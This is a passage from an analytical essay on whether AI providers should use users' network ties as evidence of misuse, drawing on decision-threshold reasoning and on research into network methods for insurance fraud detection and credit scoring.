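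In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski compares this to watching a person and their reflection move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell from the movements alone whether the person was moving the image or the image was moving the person.

*Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) proves that if ties form according to certain mathematical models, their overall pattern reveals enough about people's hidden traits for researchers to separate influence from selection. A large provider has plenty of data for this method, but the assumptions may not hold. The method requires that, once a researcher knows where a person sits in the network, a neighbour's behaviour reveals nothing more about that person's traits. Shared addresses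 and payment cards are also a poor record of who knows whom.

If the odds of misuse are 40 times higher among users with a particular tie, that tie is useful for choosing which accounts to review, whatever explains the association. The explanation matters more when the provider wants to predict the effect of an intervention. Banning a user might protect their contacts if the user is teaching them to evade safeguards, but not if the contacts were already determined to do so. A provider could test for influence by sending warnings to randomly chosen suspicious users and seeing whether their contacts' behaviour changes.

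The reason connected requesters ask similar questions also affects how long their connection remains useful as evidence. If an outbreak has caused a group of laboratories to ask similar questions, a likelihood ratio estimated before the outbreak will overstate the danger. When the same circumstances produce both the ties and the questions, a monitor that treats the two as independent evidence will count one fact twice.

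### When to act on a probability

Suppose a provider must either ban an account or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the account belongs to a misuser, F the cost of a false positive (banning an innocent user) and N the cost of a false negative (failing to ban a misuser). The expected cost of a ban is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pN. Banning is better when pN is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

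p > F / (F + N)

Elkan derives a more general version that also accounts for the harms and benefits of correct decisions. N should include only the harm that a ban would prevent. If the misuser would open another account, N may be small even if the misuse is serious.

To continue the invented example, suppose a wrongful ban causes 50 units of harm and banning a misuser prevents 100. The threshold is 50 / 150, or about 33%. The tie alone gives a probability of just under 4%, so it cannot justify a ban. If the provider banned all 5,195 linked accounts anyway, it would prevent 20,000 units of harm and cause almost 250,000.

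A review does less harm than a ban. Suppose that each review does 1 unit of harm, counting staff time and lost privacy, and that reviewers go on to ban 80% of the misusers they examine and 2% of the innocent users. Reviewing all 5,195 linked accounts does 5,195 units of harm. It catches 160 misusers, which prevents 16,000 units of harm, and leads to about 100 wrongful bans, which do about 5,000. The net benefit is about 5,800 units, so the tie justifies a review even though it falls far short of justifying a ban.

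Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, developed this kind of reasoning for doctors. They calculate one threshold for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without a test. A doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between the two. In the invented example, the expected loss is 2 + 19p for a review, including the mistakes that follow it, 100p for doing nothing, and 50(1 − p) for an immediate ban. A review is therefore the best choice when p is between about 2.5% and 70%.

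Double counting can therefore change the decision. If the tie and the content flag were independent, the 71% probability would barely justify an immediate ban. If the true probability is 19%, the provider should review the accounts first. A provider that wrongly assumed independence would immediately ban about 620 people, 500 of them innocent, and do about twice as much harm as it prevented.

The consequences of mistakes are hard to measure, and a provider may underestimate the harm of a wrongful ban if it considers only the lost subscription. It may also count the severity of misuse twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar error in medicine, where doctors sometimes use the same outcomes to define a disease and to measure the benefit of treating it. Severity would be counted twice if a monitor gave an account a higher probability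 of misuse because smallpox is so deadly, and the provider then lowered its threshold for the same reason. Severity should affect the threshold, but it is not evidence of the user's intent.

Some philosophers also object to penalising people on statistical evidence alone, however high the probability. A calculation of costs doesn't answer that objection.

### Catastrophic misuse

The invented figures for harm are arguably far too low for biological weapons. If a missed misuser could kill thousands of people, even a tiny probability of misuse might justify a ban. The formula supports this up to a point. In Elkan's illustrative figures for credit card payments, the bank should refuse a $20 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 34%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%, so it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

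Taken literally, though, this reasoning would justify banning almost everyone. In the invented example, even accounts with no tie have a 0.08% probability of misuse. If missing one misuser were more than about 1,250 times as bad as one wrongful ban, the provider should ban those accounts too, and the tie would make no difference to the decision.

The harm of wrongful bans depends partly on how many there are. A colleague may be able to take over the work of one wrongly banned vaccine researcher, but banning the whole field may delay vaccines that would protect people from an attack or a natural outbreak. Large providers already ban many accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million the company reported for the previous six months. These include bans for reasons such as use from unsupported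 countries. If 1% of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes, 114,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period, but that figure, like YouTube's, leaves out uncorrected mistakes.

The case for a ban also depends on the alternatives, because a ban should get credit only for the harm it prevents beyond what a milder response would prevent. Suppose that a missed misuser would cause 100,000 units of harm, and that a ban does 50 units of harm to an innocent user, while blocking the account from dangerous biology does only 2. If the block prevents 99.9% of the harm that a ban would, the ban prevents only another 100 units and does 48 more units of harm to each innocent user. A ban is then justified only if the probability of misuse is above 48 / 148, or about 32%, and the tie alone is not nearly enough to establish that.

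If the block prevents only 95% of the harm, however, the ban prevents another 5,000 units and the threshold falls to about 1%, so the tie would justify a ban. The objection is strongest when less restrictive responses leave a lot of serious harm that a ban would stop. This condition is hard to meet, because a determined misuser who can get around a block may also be able to open a new account. And if an answer is so dangerous that a 4% chance of misuse is unacceptable, the provider should consider refusing it to users without ties too, since they include 80% of the misusers in the invented example.

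## What networks add to fraud detection

For years, insurers and banks have used people's connections to look for fraud, and their investigators find out whether at least some of the suspects are guilty. Their data are a better guide to the evidential value of real ties than an invented likelihood ratio of 40. The most useful figure for a monitor is incremental value, which is how much a relational signal improves a model that already includes the person's own conduct. In the studies below, it ranges from very large to slightly negative, and it tends to be largest when the model has little other information about the case.

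### How suspicion spreads

Score propagation passes suspicion along ties from known bad cases to the cases near them. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses BiRank, a relative of the PageRank algorithm that ranks web pages. PageRank ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, and the insurance version gives a claim a high score if it is close to known frauds.

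The network has two sets of nodes, the claims and the parties to them (policyholders, brokers, garages, and experts who assess the damage). Each tie joins a claim to a party, so claims are connected to each other only through the parties they share.

The researchers make a list, c⁰, with a 1 for every known fraud and a 0 for every other claim. They then repeat two updates until the scores settle:

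p = Sᵀc

c = αSp + (1 − α)c⁰

Here c is the list of claim scores and p the list of party scores. S is a table with a row for each claim and a column for each party. If a claim with m parties involves a party who appears in n claims, the entry for that pair is 1 / √(mn). All other entries are 0. Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped.

The first update gives each party a weighted sum of the scores of its claims. The second gives each claim a weighted sum of its parties' scores, multiplies it by α, and adds 1 − α if the claim is a known fraud. With α = 0.85, each known fraud receives another 0.15 in every round, so it keeps raising the scores of the parties and claims connected to it.

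The paper illustrates this with five claims and four parties. Investigators have found that claim C4 is fraudulent and claim C2 is legitimate, but nobody has investigated the other three. The starting scores do not affect the final ones, so the table can start from c⁰, which makes the steps easy to follow.

| Claim | Parties | Status | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
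| C1 | P1, P2, P3 | Unknown | 0.123 | 0.140 | 0.144 |
| C2 | P1, P4 | Legitimate | 0 | 0.053 | 0.089 |
| C3 | P2, P3 | Unknown | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| C4 | P3 | Fraudulent | 0.363 | 0.287 | 0.262 |
| C5 | P3, P4 | Unknown | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.125 |

In the first round, suspicion moves from C4 to its only party, P3, and then to the other claims that involve P3. C2 shares no party with C4, so suspicion reaches C2 only in the second round, through P1 and P4.

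C2 ends up with a third of the proven fraud's score even though investigators have cleared it. The list c⁰ cannot show that a claim has been cleared, because cleared claims and unexamined claims both get a 0. An AI monitor that worked this way would keep raising the score of a user whom a reviewer had already cleared. The scores also only rank claims and are not probabilities.

### The insurance study

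Óskarsdóttir and colleagues used a couple of million claims from one insurer, covering six years of motor, fire, liability and work accident insurance. They first checked for homophily, since propagation makes sense only if frauds tend to be near other frauds. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (Campo and Antonio, 2024) describes a standard measure of homophily called dyadicity, which is the number of connections between frauds divided by the number expected if ties were random. The expected number is about n(n − 1)ρ / 2, where n is the number of fraudulent claims and ρ is the probability that any two claims are connected. In the paper's made-up network of seven claims, the dyadicity is 2.5, so frauds are connected to each other two and a half times as often as expected by chance.

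The pattern is weaker in the real data. Two claims that share a party are two steps apart, because the path runs from claim to party to claim. On average, known frauds make up 0.269% of the claims two steps from a fraudulent claim, about 1.7 times the 0.154% found two steps from a legitimate one. At four steps, the difference almost disappears (0.0894% and 0.0884%). A trace of homophily remains at that distance, since cleared claims are still scarcer around frauds (0.135%) than around legitimate claims (0.196%).

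How strongly a connection points to fraud depends on the kind of tie. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues looked at pairs of investigated claims that shared two parties. When both parties were people, both claims were fraudulent in 71% of pairs and only one was in 12%. When one party was a person and the other a company, the figures were 33% and 30%. Two people who are repeatedly involved in the same accidents may well be working together, but most drivers return to the same garage. The figures for people may come from only 49 pairs, because the exact percentages match 35 pairs with two fraudulent claims, 6 with one and 8 with none.

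The researchers then tested whether the network helped find fraud in motor claims. They spread suspicion only from frauds in the first five years and tested their models on claims from the sixth, so that a fraud could not raise its own score. They used all the investigated claims from that year and a random sample of about 20,000 others, and set aside 30% for the final test. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to help rank the features by importance. The final models were logistic regressions, a simple statistical method that insurers already use widely.

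The claim features included the amount, the age of the contract, the delay before reporting, and the policyholder's earlier claims. The features based on propagated scores were the claim's own score and summaries of the scores around it. The neighbourhood counts covered the number of parties, the number of claims two steps away, and the shares of those claims known to be fraudulent or legitimate.

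The table gives two measures of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random known fraud above a random other claim, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUPR summarises precision across all thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.018 on it, because 1.8% of the claims in the test were known frauds.

| Features in the model | AUROC | AUPR | Known frauds in the top-ranked tenth of claims |
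|---|---|---|---|
| Claim features | 0.662 | 0.030 | 21% |
| Propagated scores | 0.660 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Neighbourhood counts | 0.719 | 0.048 | 33% |
| All of these | 0.792 | 0.081 | 38% |

Adding the network to the claim features therefore raised AUROC by 0.13 and nearly tripled AUPR. With the network, an insurer that could review only a tenth of its claims would catch almost twice as many known frauds. Most of the claims it reviewed would still be innocent as far as anyone knew, because known frauds are under 0.5% of all this insurer's claims and would be less than about 2% of those reviewed.

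Simple counts did better than propagated scores when each was used alone. The paper reports no result for the two combined without the claim features, so it is unclear how much the scores add to the counts.

The gain also overstates how much can be learned from other people's frauds. The claims two steps away include the policyholder's own earlier claims, because the path can run through the policyholder. If one of those was fraudulent, the network features count the policyholder's own conduct as a connection. Another strong feature, the number of parties to the claim, describes the claim itself, not anyone's past. The study does not separate the effects of these features from the effect of association with a fraudster, and an AI provider would need to. If a user's old account is in the network as a neighbour, a good result may show only that people who misused the service before tend to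 do it again.

### Who gets investigated

The insurer investigated fewer than 1% of its claims each year, using business rules to help choose them. One rule flagged a claim if any of its parties also had a known fraudulent claim. Network connections therefore influenced which claims were investigated and could become known frauds, and the researchers then tested whether the network predicted known frauds.

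An invented example shows how misleading this can be. An insurer has 100,000 claims, 10,000 of them tied to a known fraud. Exactly 2% of the tied claims and 2% of the others are fraudulent. The insurer investigates 5% of the tied claims and 0.5% of the others, and its investigators never make a mistake.

| | Tied claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Actual frauds | 200 | 1,800 |
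| Claims investigated | 500 | 450 |
| Frauds found | 10 | 9 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Recorded fraud is ten times as common among the tied claims, although the tie is not evidence of fraud. If the insurer trains a model on these records and counts every uninvestigated claim as legitimate, the model will recommend investigating even more tied claims. The frauds found this way then become reasons to suspect the claims connected to them.

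Óskarsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and examine it by building one set of models to predict which claims the insurer had investigated and another to predict which were known frauds. When they used neighbourhood counts alone, the insurer's rule about ties to a known fraud helped to predict investigation but not fraud. Such ties may still be useful, because the share of nearby claims that were fraudulent did help to predict fraud.

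Surprisingly, the share of nearby claims that investigators had cleared also predicted fraud, and almost as strongly. Cleared neighbours should make a claim less suspicious if ties matter only because fraudsters stick together. A likely explanation is that claims near investigated claims are more likely to be investigated themselves, and only investigated claims can become known frauds. The researchers warn that their network features overlap so much that the individual effects are hard to interpret.

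Other results suggest that the network does carry information about fraud. Neighbourhood counts predicted fraud better than they predicted investigation (an AUROC of 0.719 against 0.681), and so did the propagated scores (0.660 against 0.634). Claim features predicted investigation better than fraud (0.691 against 0.662). If the network reflected only whom the insurer chose to investigate, it should have predicted investigation better than fraud. This is not conclusive, because an investigator who knows about a suspicious tie may also be more willing to call a doubtful claim fraudulent.

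The best remedy is to investigate some claims at random. In the invented example, random checks would find the same 2% fraud rate in both groups. An AI provider could have staff review a random sample of accounts without telling them which ones have ties to banned users. Very rare misuse would require an enormous sample, but random review is practical for more common problems such as scams and resale.

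Researchers can also study the bias through simulation. Campo and Antonio built a program that generates artificial insurance data in which each claim is labeled with whether it was actually fraudulent and what the investigation found, if there was one. The program can also generate data in which the network has no effect on fraud, which researchers could use to see how much apparent homophily comes solely from the choice of which claims to investigate.

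### Hubs

A hub is a node with an unusually large number of ties. In the insurance network, the typical policyholder appears in one claim, but one garage appears in more than 10,000 and one expert in almost 126,000. Brokers are 0.4% of the parties but account for 28% of the ties.

Óskarsdóttir and colleagues show part of the real network around a garage with 501 claims. Investigators had found six of the claims fraudulent and four legitimate, and the other 491 had no label. Under the insurer's rule, the garage links all its customers to a known fraud. Most of them probably chose it because it was nearby and have never met each other.

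The square root in S limits this problem. When suspicion passes from one three-party claim to another through a party with n claims, the method multiplies it by 1 / (3n), apart from the shrinkage by α. The multiplier is 1/6 for a policyholder with two claims and 1/1,503 for the garage, about 250 times smaller. This adjustment is called degree normalisation because a node's degree is its number of ties.

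Normalisation dilutes the suspicion that each customer receives, but it doesn't stop suspicion from spreading. A garage's size can also still affect its score. If the claims at two garages have the same average score and number of parties, the one with four times as many claims gets twice the score. The researchers' models also use the highest score among a claim's parties, so a large garage can still make its customers look suspicious.

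Diluting the suspicion is the wrong response if the garage's owner helps customers invent damage. A large number of claims then means greater harm, and normalisation hides the connection between them. The number of ties alone cannot distinguish a corrupt garage from a popular one. If six of ten investigated claims are fraudulent, the rate may be high because the insurer picked claims that already looked suspicious. A random check of the garage's other claims would be much better evidence.

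AI providers encounter both kinds of hub. An IP address that a phone company shares among thousands of customers is like a popular garage, and the account farm whose proxies carried the orthopoxvirus application is more like a corrupt one. A monitor that divides suspicion by the number of users would protect the phone company's customers but might miss the account farm. A classifier like Cloudflare's could help tell the two apart.

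### Other kinds of fraud

Van Vlasselaer and colleagues used personalised PageRank to spread suspicion from known frauds in social security, and Óskarsdóttir and colleagues adopted the idea in their insurance study. The earlier method also gave less weight to old frauds and old ties, which the insurance study did not do. Age matters for AI accounts too, because an address that belonged to a banned user last year may belong to a stranger now.

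The same group developed APATE, a system for detecting credit card fraud. According to *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (Azarm, Acar and van Zeelt, 2024), APATE connects cards with merchants, calculates each card's and merchant's exposure to confirmed fraud, and gives these scores to an ordinary classifier along with more traditional features. Azarm and colleagues tested a similar score on about 49 million payments at the Dutch bank ING, of which 3,198 (about 0.0065%) were fraudulent. Their basic model used six features, such as the amount and the payment channel.

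The score raised the AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.76. Precision and recall (the share of frauds that a model catches) stayed at 0.99, but these figures must mostly reflect the legitimate payments, since a model with an AUROC of 0.76 could not detect such rare fraud so accurately. The score was the second most important of the seven features in the new model, which shows that a feature can rank high in importance and still add little accuracy. Some of this small gain may come from the accounts' own records, because the calculation starts from each account's history of fraud.

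*Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) examines Belgian companies and their administrators, some of whom had lied to get insurance or pay less for it. It also uses a public dataset on fraud by healthcare providers.

Some fraud-detection models use the characteristics of companies and people up to two steps away in the network, but not whether any of them have committed fraud. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on ten datasets covering online reviews, payments, loans and social media accounts. Its simplest use of the network adds summaries of the neighbours' features, such as averages, to the inputs of an ordinary model built from decision trees.

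The table shows how much ties added to detection in each case. If a study reports both AUROC and AUPR, the table gives the better-suited measure. AUROC figures are not comparable with AUPR figures.

| Study | What the model looked for | Measure | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Óskarsdóttir and colleagues | Fraudulent motor claims | AUPR | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Azarm and colleagues | Fraudulent payments | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.76 |
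| Vandervorst and colleagues | Fraudulent companies | AUPR | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Vandervorst and colleagues | Fraudulent administrators | AUPR | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Vandervorst and colleagues | Fraudulent healthcare providers | AUPR | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Tang and colleagues | Average of nine datasets | AUPR | 0.550 | 0.590 |
| Tang and colleagues | Illicit payments (Elliptic) | AUPR | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Tang and colleagues | Anomalous social media accounts (T-Social) | AUPR | 0.166 | 0.973 |

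Ties helped more with administrators than with companies. The basic model knew only an administrator's age group and gender, so the companies they ran supplied much of the useful information. For healthcare providers, four facts about their own billing were enough, and information about their patients made the model slightly worse. This result contradicts Vandervorst and colleagues' argument that their method should do at least as well as a model without ties. A model that used only a provider's position in the network scored 0.09, compared with about 0.08 for guessing.

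The ten datasets in *GADBench* follow a similar pattern. The three with the largest gains, including T-Social, have ten features per case, fewer than any of the others. Elliptic has 166 and gained almost nothing. A new AI account also has little history, so ties may help a provider most with new users, who also have the least history to counter a misleading tie.

### Simple and complex models

Graph neural networks make more elaborate use of ties. They start with a list of facts about each node and repeatedly combine it with the neighbours' lists, using weights learned from labelled cases. After two rounds, each list contains information from nodes up to two ties away.

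In *GADBench*, the best of these networks had an average AUPR of 0.496, compared with 0.590 for decision trees with neighbour summaries. Even trees that ignored the ties beat the best network, at 0.550. Tang and colleagues suggest that bad cases often form several scattered clusters. Decision trees can separate each cluster from the innocent cases around it, while graph neural networks tend to draw one smooth boundary. The networks were more competitive on datasets whose features come from text, which may matter to AI providers because requests are mostly text.

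Complex models can have particular trouble with new cases. In a separate test on Elliptic, one of the strongest graph neural networks had an AUPR of 0.866 when it was trained with access to the test cases' features and ties, but not their labels. When Tang and colleagues withheld those cases until the test, its AUPR fell to 0.225, while that of the trees with neighbour summaries fell only from 0.896 to 0.762. On a dataset of overdue loans, a different graph neural network did best with new cases, but every model did badly.

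Vandervorst and colleagues also found that trees with neighbour features had a higher AUPR than every graph neural network they tried. On companies, the closest graph neural network scored 0.76 to the trees' 0.77, but it took more than an hour to train, while the trees took 28 seconds.

Looking further through the network seldom helps. Tang and colleagues found no significant gain beyond two steps. In *Let Relations Speak* (2026), Zuo, He and colleagues combined a graph neural network with a language model, and accuracy peaked at two steps and fell at three. They attribute the fall to over-smoothing, in which repeatedly mixing each node's information with that of its connections makes all the nodes look alike.

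The combined model had an AUROC of 0.98 on Amazon reviewers and 0.92 on Yelp reviews, higher than the graph neural networks in the same comparison. That comparison did not include decision trees that use neighbour summaries. In *GADBench*, such trees had already reached 0.99 and 0.96 on the same two sources, although they were trained on 70% of the cases and the newer model on only 40%.

Zuo and colleagues also gave the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers for each case and its neighbours as plain text. Without further training, it did no better than guessing on any of three datasets. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and current models may do much better. But a provider that adds a list of connected accounts to a case file should test whether its monitor can use the list.

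### Where AI misuse resembles fraud

Connections help reveal fraud partly because fraudsters often need accomplices. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues cite research finding that two thirds of criminals commit crimes with others. Fraudsters also reuse cars, bank accounts and garages. Investigators can often establish whether a claimed accident happened. Some AI misuse shares these features, but dangerous dual-use research may have none of them.

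| Feature of fraud | Scams, resale and distillation | Dangerous dual-use research |
|---|---|---|
| Several people take part | Usually, often under one operator | One person can ask alone |
| They reuse resources | Yes, but they can replace accounts and proxies cheaply | A lone user may have only one account and device |
| Investigators can check what happened | Often, from victims, false identities or resale records | Rarely, because the harm may lie in the future and depends on intent |

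The insurance results are therefore a reasonable guide for scams and distillation. The most useful ties will probably be those that suggest a shared operator or joint action, such as two people appearing together in several claims.

For dual-use research, a provider has far fewer confirmed cases to learn from. The bank's model had 3,198 frauds, and even with that many, its network score could add little. A provider may know of only a handful of users who certainly wanted to cause biological harm. If it treats every ban as proof of misuse, it will also be training its monitor on its own earlier suspicions, much as the insurer did.

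Providers also ban accounts for many reasons. If a monitor spread suspicion from every banned account, a virologist could get a high score for sharing an address with someone banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country. The provider could start only from accounts banned for dangerous biology, but it might then have too few cases to test whether the scores work.

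## What friends and contacts reveal about borrowers

Fraudsters often need accomplices, so their contacts are natural suspects, but a borrower can miss a payment without anyone's help. If information about a borrower's friends still helps predict repayment, this is probably because friends resemble each other, influence each other or share the same circumstances. Lending is therefore a closer match than fraud for the case of the virologist and the banned user, who are connected only by association once an identity check has shown that they are different people. Lenders also find out whether almost every loan they made was repaid, although not whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

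### Two studies of one lending site

Prosper.com is an American website where people lend money to strangers. Between 2006 and 2008, a borrower posted a listing for a loan of $1,000 to $25,000, and lenders bid for shares as small as about $50. Lenders saw a credit grade and part of the borrower's credit history, but not a name. Borrowers could also display their ties by joining a group run by a leader or by listing friends, who could write an endorsement or bid on the loan themselves. Neither friends nor group members had to pay if the borrower defaulted.

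*Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, 2013) concludes that friendships are a sign of good credit. Borrowers with friends on the site were more likely to get a loan, paid less interest and defaulted less. An earlier draft, *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms* (2009), reports results for different kinds of friend. It covers 205,132 listings from January 2007 to May 2008, of which 16,500 became loans. The table gives hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.9 means that loans with that kind of friend defaulted at 90% of the rate of otherwise similar loans.

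| Borrower's friends | Hazard ratio for default |
|---|---|
| All friends | No significant effect |
| Friends whose identity Prosper had not verified | 1.05 (not significant) |
| Friends registered as lenders | 0.91 |
| Friends who had already lent on the site | 0.88 |
| Lender friends who bid on this loan | 0.86 |
| Lender friends who bid and won a share | 0.79 |

Freedman and Jin (2014), in *The Information Value of Online Social Networks*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They studied 293,808 listings from June 2006 to July 2008 and followed the resulting 25,008 loans for their full three years. The next table compares loans with each tie to similar loans without it. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the return accounts for the interest rate and the pattern of repayment.

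| Tie | Share of loans | Chance of getting the loan | Chance of being late or in default in a given month | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a group | 42.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| Group leader endorsed but did not bid | 2.7% | +1.0 | −0.1 (not significant) | +1.9 |
| Group leader endorsed and bid | 11.7% | +6.2 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Friend endorsed but did not bid | 15.3% | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
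| Friend endorsed and bid | 4.1% | +3.4 | −4.1 | +6.0 |

Only 8.5% of listings in this market became loans. Lenders favoured borrowers who had any of these ties, but for most of the ties they were wrong to do so.

### Why the studies disagree

Both studies found that borrowers defaulted less when friends put money into their loans, and that this kind of friendship had the largest effect. Their headline findings differ mainly because they emphasize different ties. Only 1,025 of Freedman and Jin's loans had friends who both endorsed the borrower and bid, so such friends can be a good sign even if most borrowers with ties are worse risks. Even in the 2009 draft, the number of friends alone did not predict default.

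Other differences may explain why Freedman and Jin found slightly higher risk where Lin and colleagues found no clear effect. Freedman and Jin's data start earlier, when about 70% of loans went to group members. They counted any late payment, whereas Lin and colleagues counted a loan as defaulted once a payment was two months late. Also, three-year loans made in 2007 or 2008 had not reached the end of their term by October 2009.

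A friend's bid might improve repayment because borrowers feel more pressure to repay a friend, or it might reflect what the friend already knew about the borrower. Lin and colleagues favour the second explanation because friends usually supplied less than 1% of the money. Even a small bid puts a friend's money at risk, unlike a written endorsement, so friends have a reason to think before bidding.

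Bids from group leaders show that staking money on a loan does not always make an endorsement reliable. Until September 2007, Prosper paid leaders about $12 for each loan to a member, so a leader could profit from a small bid that attracted other lenders to a bad loan. After the payments stopped, the share of loans with a leader's endorsement and bid fell from 23% to 6% in one quarter, and loans to group members performed better. But loans with a leader's bid improved no more than other group loans, so the payments may not fully explain why those with a leader's bid had done badly.

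Repayment also varied by type of group. The monthly chance of being late or in default was 3.7 percentage points lower in groups of former students than in groups with no such common bond, and 4.7 points lower in groups based on a shared employer, place or personal connection. In military groups it was 1.4 points higher. Lenders mostly failed to distinguish between these types, but those whose early loans to group members went bad learned to lend to other borrowers instead.

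### What contacts' arrears add

The Prosper studies examined who a borrower's friends were and what they did on the site, but not whether those friends repaid their own loans. An AI monitor that raises a user's score because a contact was banned needs evidence that a contact's bad record predicts the user's behavior. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence of this kind. It combines records from a bank with over two million customers and five months of call logs from a phone company in the same country, covering almost 90 million numbers.

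Óskarsdóttir and colleagues tried to predict which of about 22,000 new credit card holders would make at least three late payments in their first year. About 4.5% did. For each person, they had bank records and personal details (such as age, postcode and spending), calling habits (how often, when and for how long the person phoned), and the arrears of the person's phone contacts. They counted the contacts in arrears and also propagated risk scores through the call network, much as in the insurance study that Óskarsdóttir also led. The table shows the results for random forests, the most accurate of the three methods they tried.

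| Information in the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bank records and personal details | 0.8993 |
| Calling habits | 0.8700 |
| Contacts' arrears, spread by PageRank | 0.8339 |
| Calling habits and contacts' arrears | 0.9154 |
| Bank records, personal details and calling habits | 0.9227 |
| All of these | 0.9224 |

Adding contacts' arrears did not improve the model once it included the borrower's own bank and calling data. The bank's estimated profit on the test cases fell slightly, from about $582,000 to $571,000. With the two simpler methods, adding the arrears raised the AUROC by 0.001 and 0.014.

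Data on contacts helped more when the model had no bank data, raising the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.915. This fits the fraud studies, where ties helped most when the model had little other data. But some of the gain in AUROC may come from the borrower's own behaviour. Several of the most useful network features counted contacts with low risk scores, and a person who phones many people will tend to have more of these contacts, whatever the contacts' finances.

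The network's structure supports the same conclusion. Dyadicity among defaulters was 0.87, meaning they had 13% fewer connections to each other than expected by chance, and they had about 19% fewer than expected to people who had not defaulted. Together these figures imply that defaulters had fewer connections overall than other people. A model given the number of each person's contacts, but no information about the contacts' arrears, would help to show how much the arrears matter.

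### Predicting repayment from the borrower's own phone

Björkegren and Grissen (2015), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, deliberately left out contacts' identities, writing that they were "hesitant to suggest that a person's lending prospects should be affected by their contacts". They studied 7,068 customers of a South American phone company who switched from prepaid to monthly billing, which gave each about $30 of credit a month. The company cancelled the service of anyone more than 15 days overdue, and 11% of the customers defaulted.

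The researchers calculated about 5,500 measures of each customer's phone use from the call and text records. Some measured how steady the usage was, and others whether it followed a monthly cycle, which might indicate a regular salary. The only social measures were basic, such as the number of contacts and how evenly a customer's calls were spread among them.

Models built on these measures of phone use had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models built on credit bureau files. They did about as well for customers who had no credit file (0.63 to 0.77). If the company had ranked the customers with files by the bureau's data and accepted the safer half, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted. Ranking them by phone use would have lowered that to 8.3%. Among customers with no file whose phone use met the same standard, 6.6% would have defaulted.

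The phone company had accepted customers with good, bad and missing credit histories to learn about their risk. The researchers could therefore see how customers behaved even if an ordinary lender would have refused them, which avoids much of the selection problem in the insurance data. The models did worse on later customers. The AUROC of one standard model fell from 0.76 to 0.60, though the phone models still did better than the bureau's data.

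Björkegren and Grissen did not test whether contacts' records would have improved their predictions. But together with the call-network results, their study suggests that a lender with detailed records of a person's own behaviour has little need for records of the person's friends. The same may be true of an AI provider with months of an account's history.

### How a friend's record can improve a score

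Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016), in *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, use a mathematical model to explain when a borrower's contacts should help a lender judge creditworthiness. The lender cannot see a person's true creditworthiness, x, but sees a record, y, which equals x plus a random error. The accuracy of an estimate is defined as one divided by the variance of its error, and c is the accuracy of a person's own record.

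People in the model prefer friends like themselves. If two people meet and their creditworthiness differs by d, they become friends with probability e^(−d²/2). Friends' true creditworthiness then differs with a variance of about 1. A friend's record also contains its own error, with a variance of 1/c. As a guide to the borrower, it therefore has a total variance of 1 + 1/c, which is an accuracy of c / (c + 1). A lender that sees the borrower's record and those of n friends has a total accuracy of

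A = c + n × c / (c + 1)

The best estimate of the borrower's creditworthiness is the average of all these records, weighted by their accuracy. If c is 1, the borrower's own record has a weight of 1 and each friend's has a weight of ½. A borrower with an average record (0) and four friends with poor ones (−1 each) gets a score of −2/3, because the friends' records together count for twice as much as the borrower's own. If c is 9, the same borrower gets about −0.29, because friends' records matter less when the borrower's own record is more reliable.

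The formula treats friends' records as independent, so it would give too much weight to four friends who all lost their jobs when one factory closed. The model also assumes that people tend to resemble their friends, and the weak clustering of defaulters in the call network is a reason to check that assumption before using the model.

### When people choose friends to suit the score

People who know how a lender calculates their scores have a reason to avoid friends with poor records. Wei and colleagues add this to the model by letting people care about their scores as well as their friendships. Friendship needs both people's consent, so the more creditworthy of the two decides. The probability that two people who meet become friends falls to e^(−sd²/2), where s measures how selective people are. The value of s is 1 when nobody cares about scores and rises as people care more.

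Selectivity has two opposite effects on accuracy. Friends are more alike, so each friend's record is a better guide, with an accuracy of cs / (c + s). But people have fewer friends, and the average number falls from N to N / √s. The average total accuracy becomes

A = c + (N / √s) × cs / (c + s)

The table shows what happens if people who would otherwise average ten friends become selective enough to halve that number (s = 4).

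| Accuracy of own record (c) | Total with ten friends (s = 1) | Total with five, more similar friends (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

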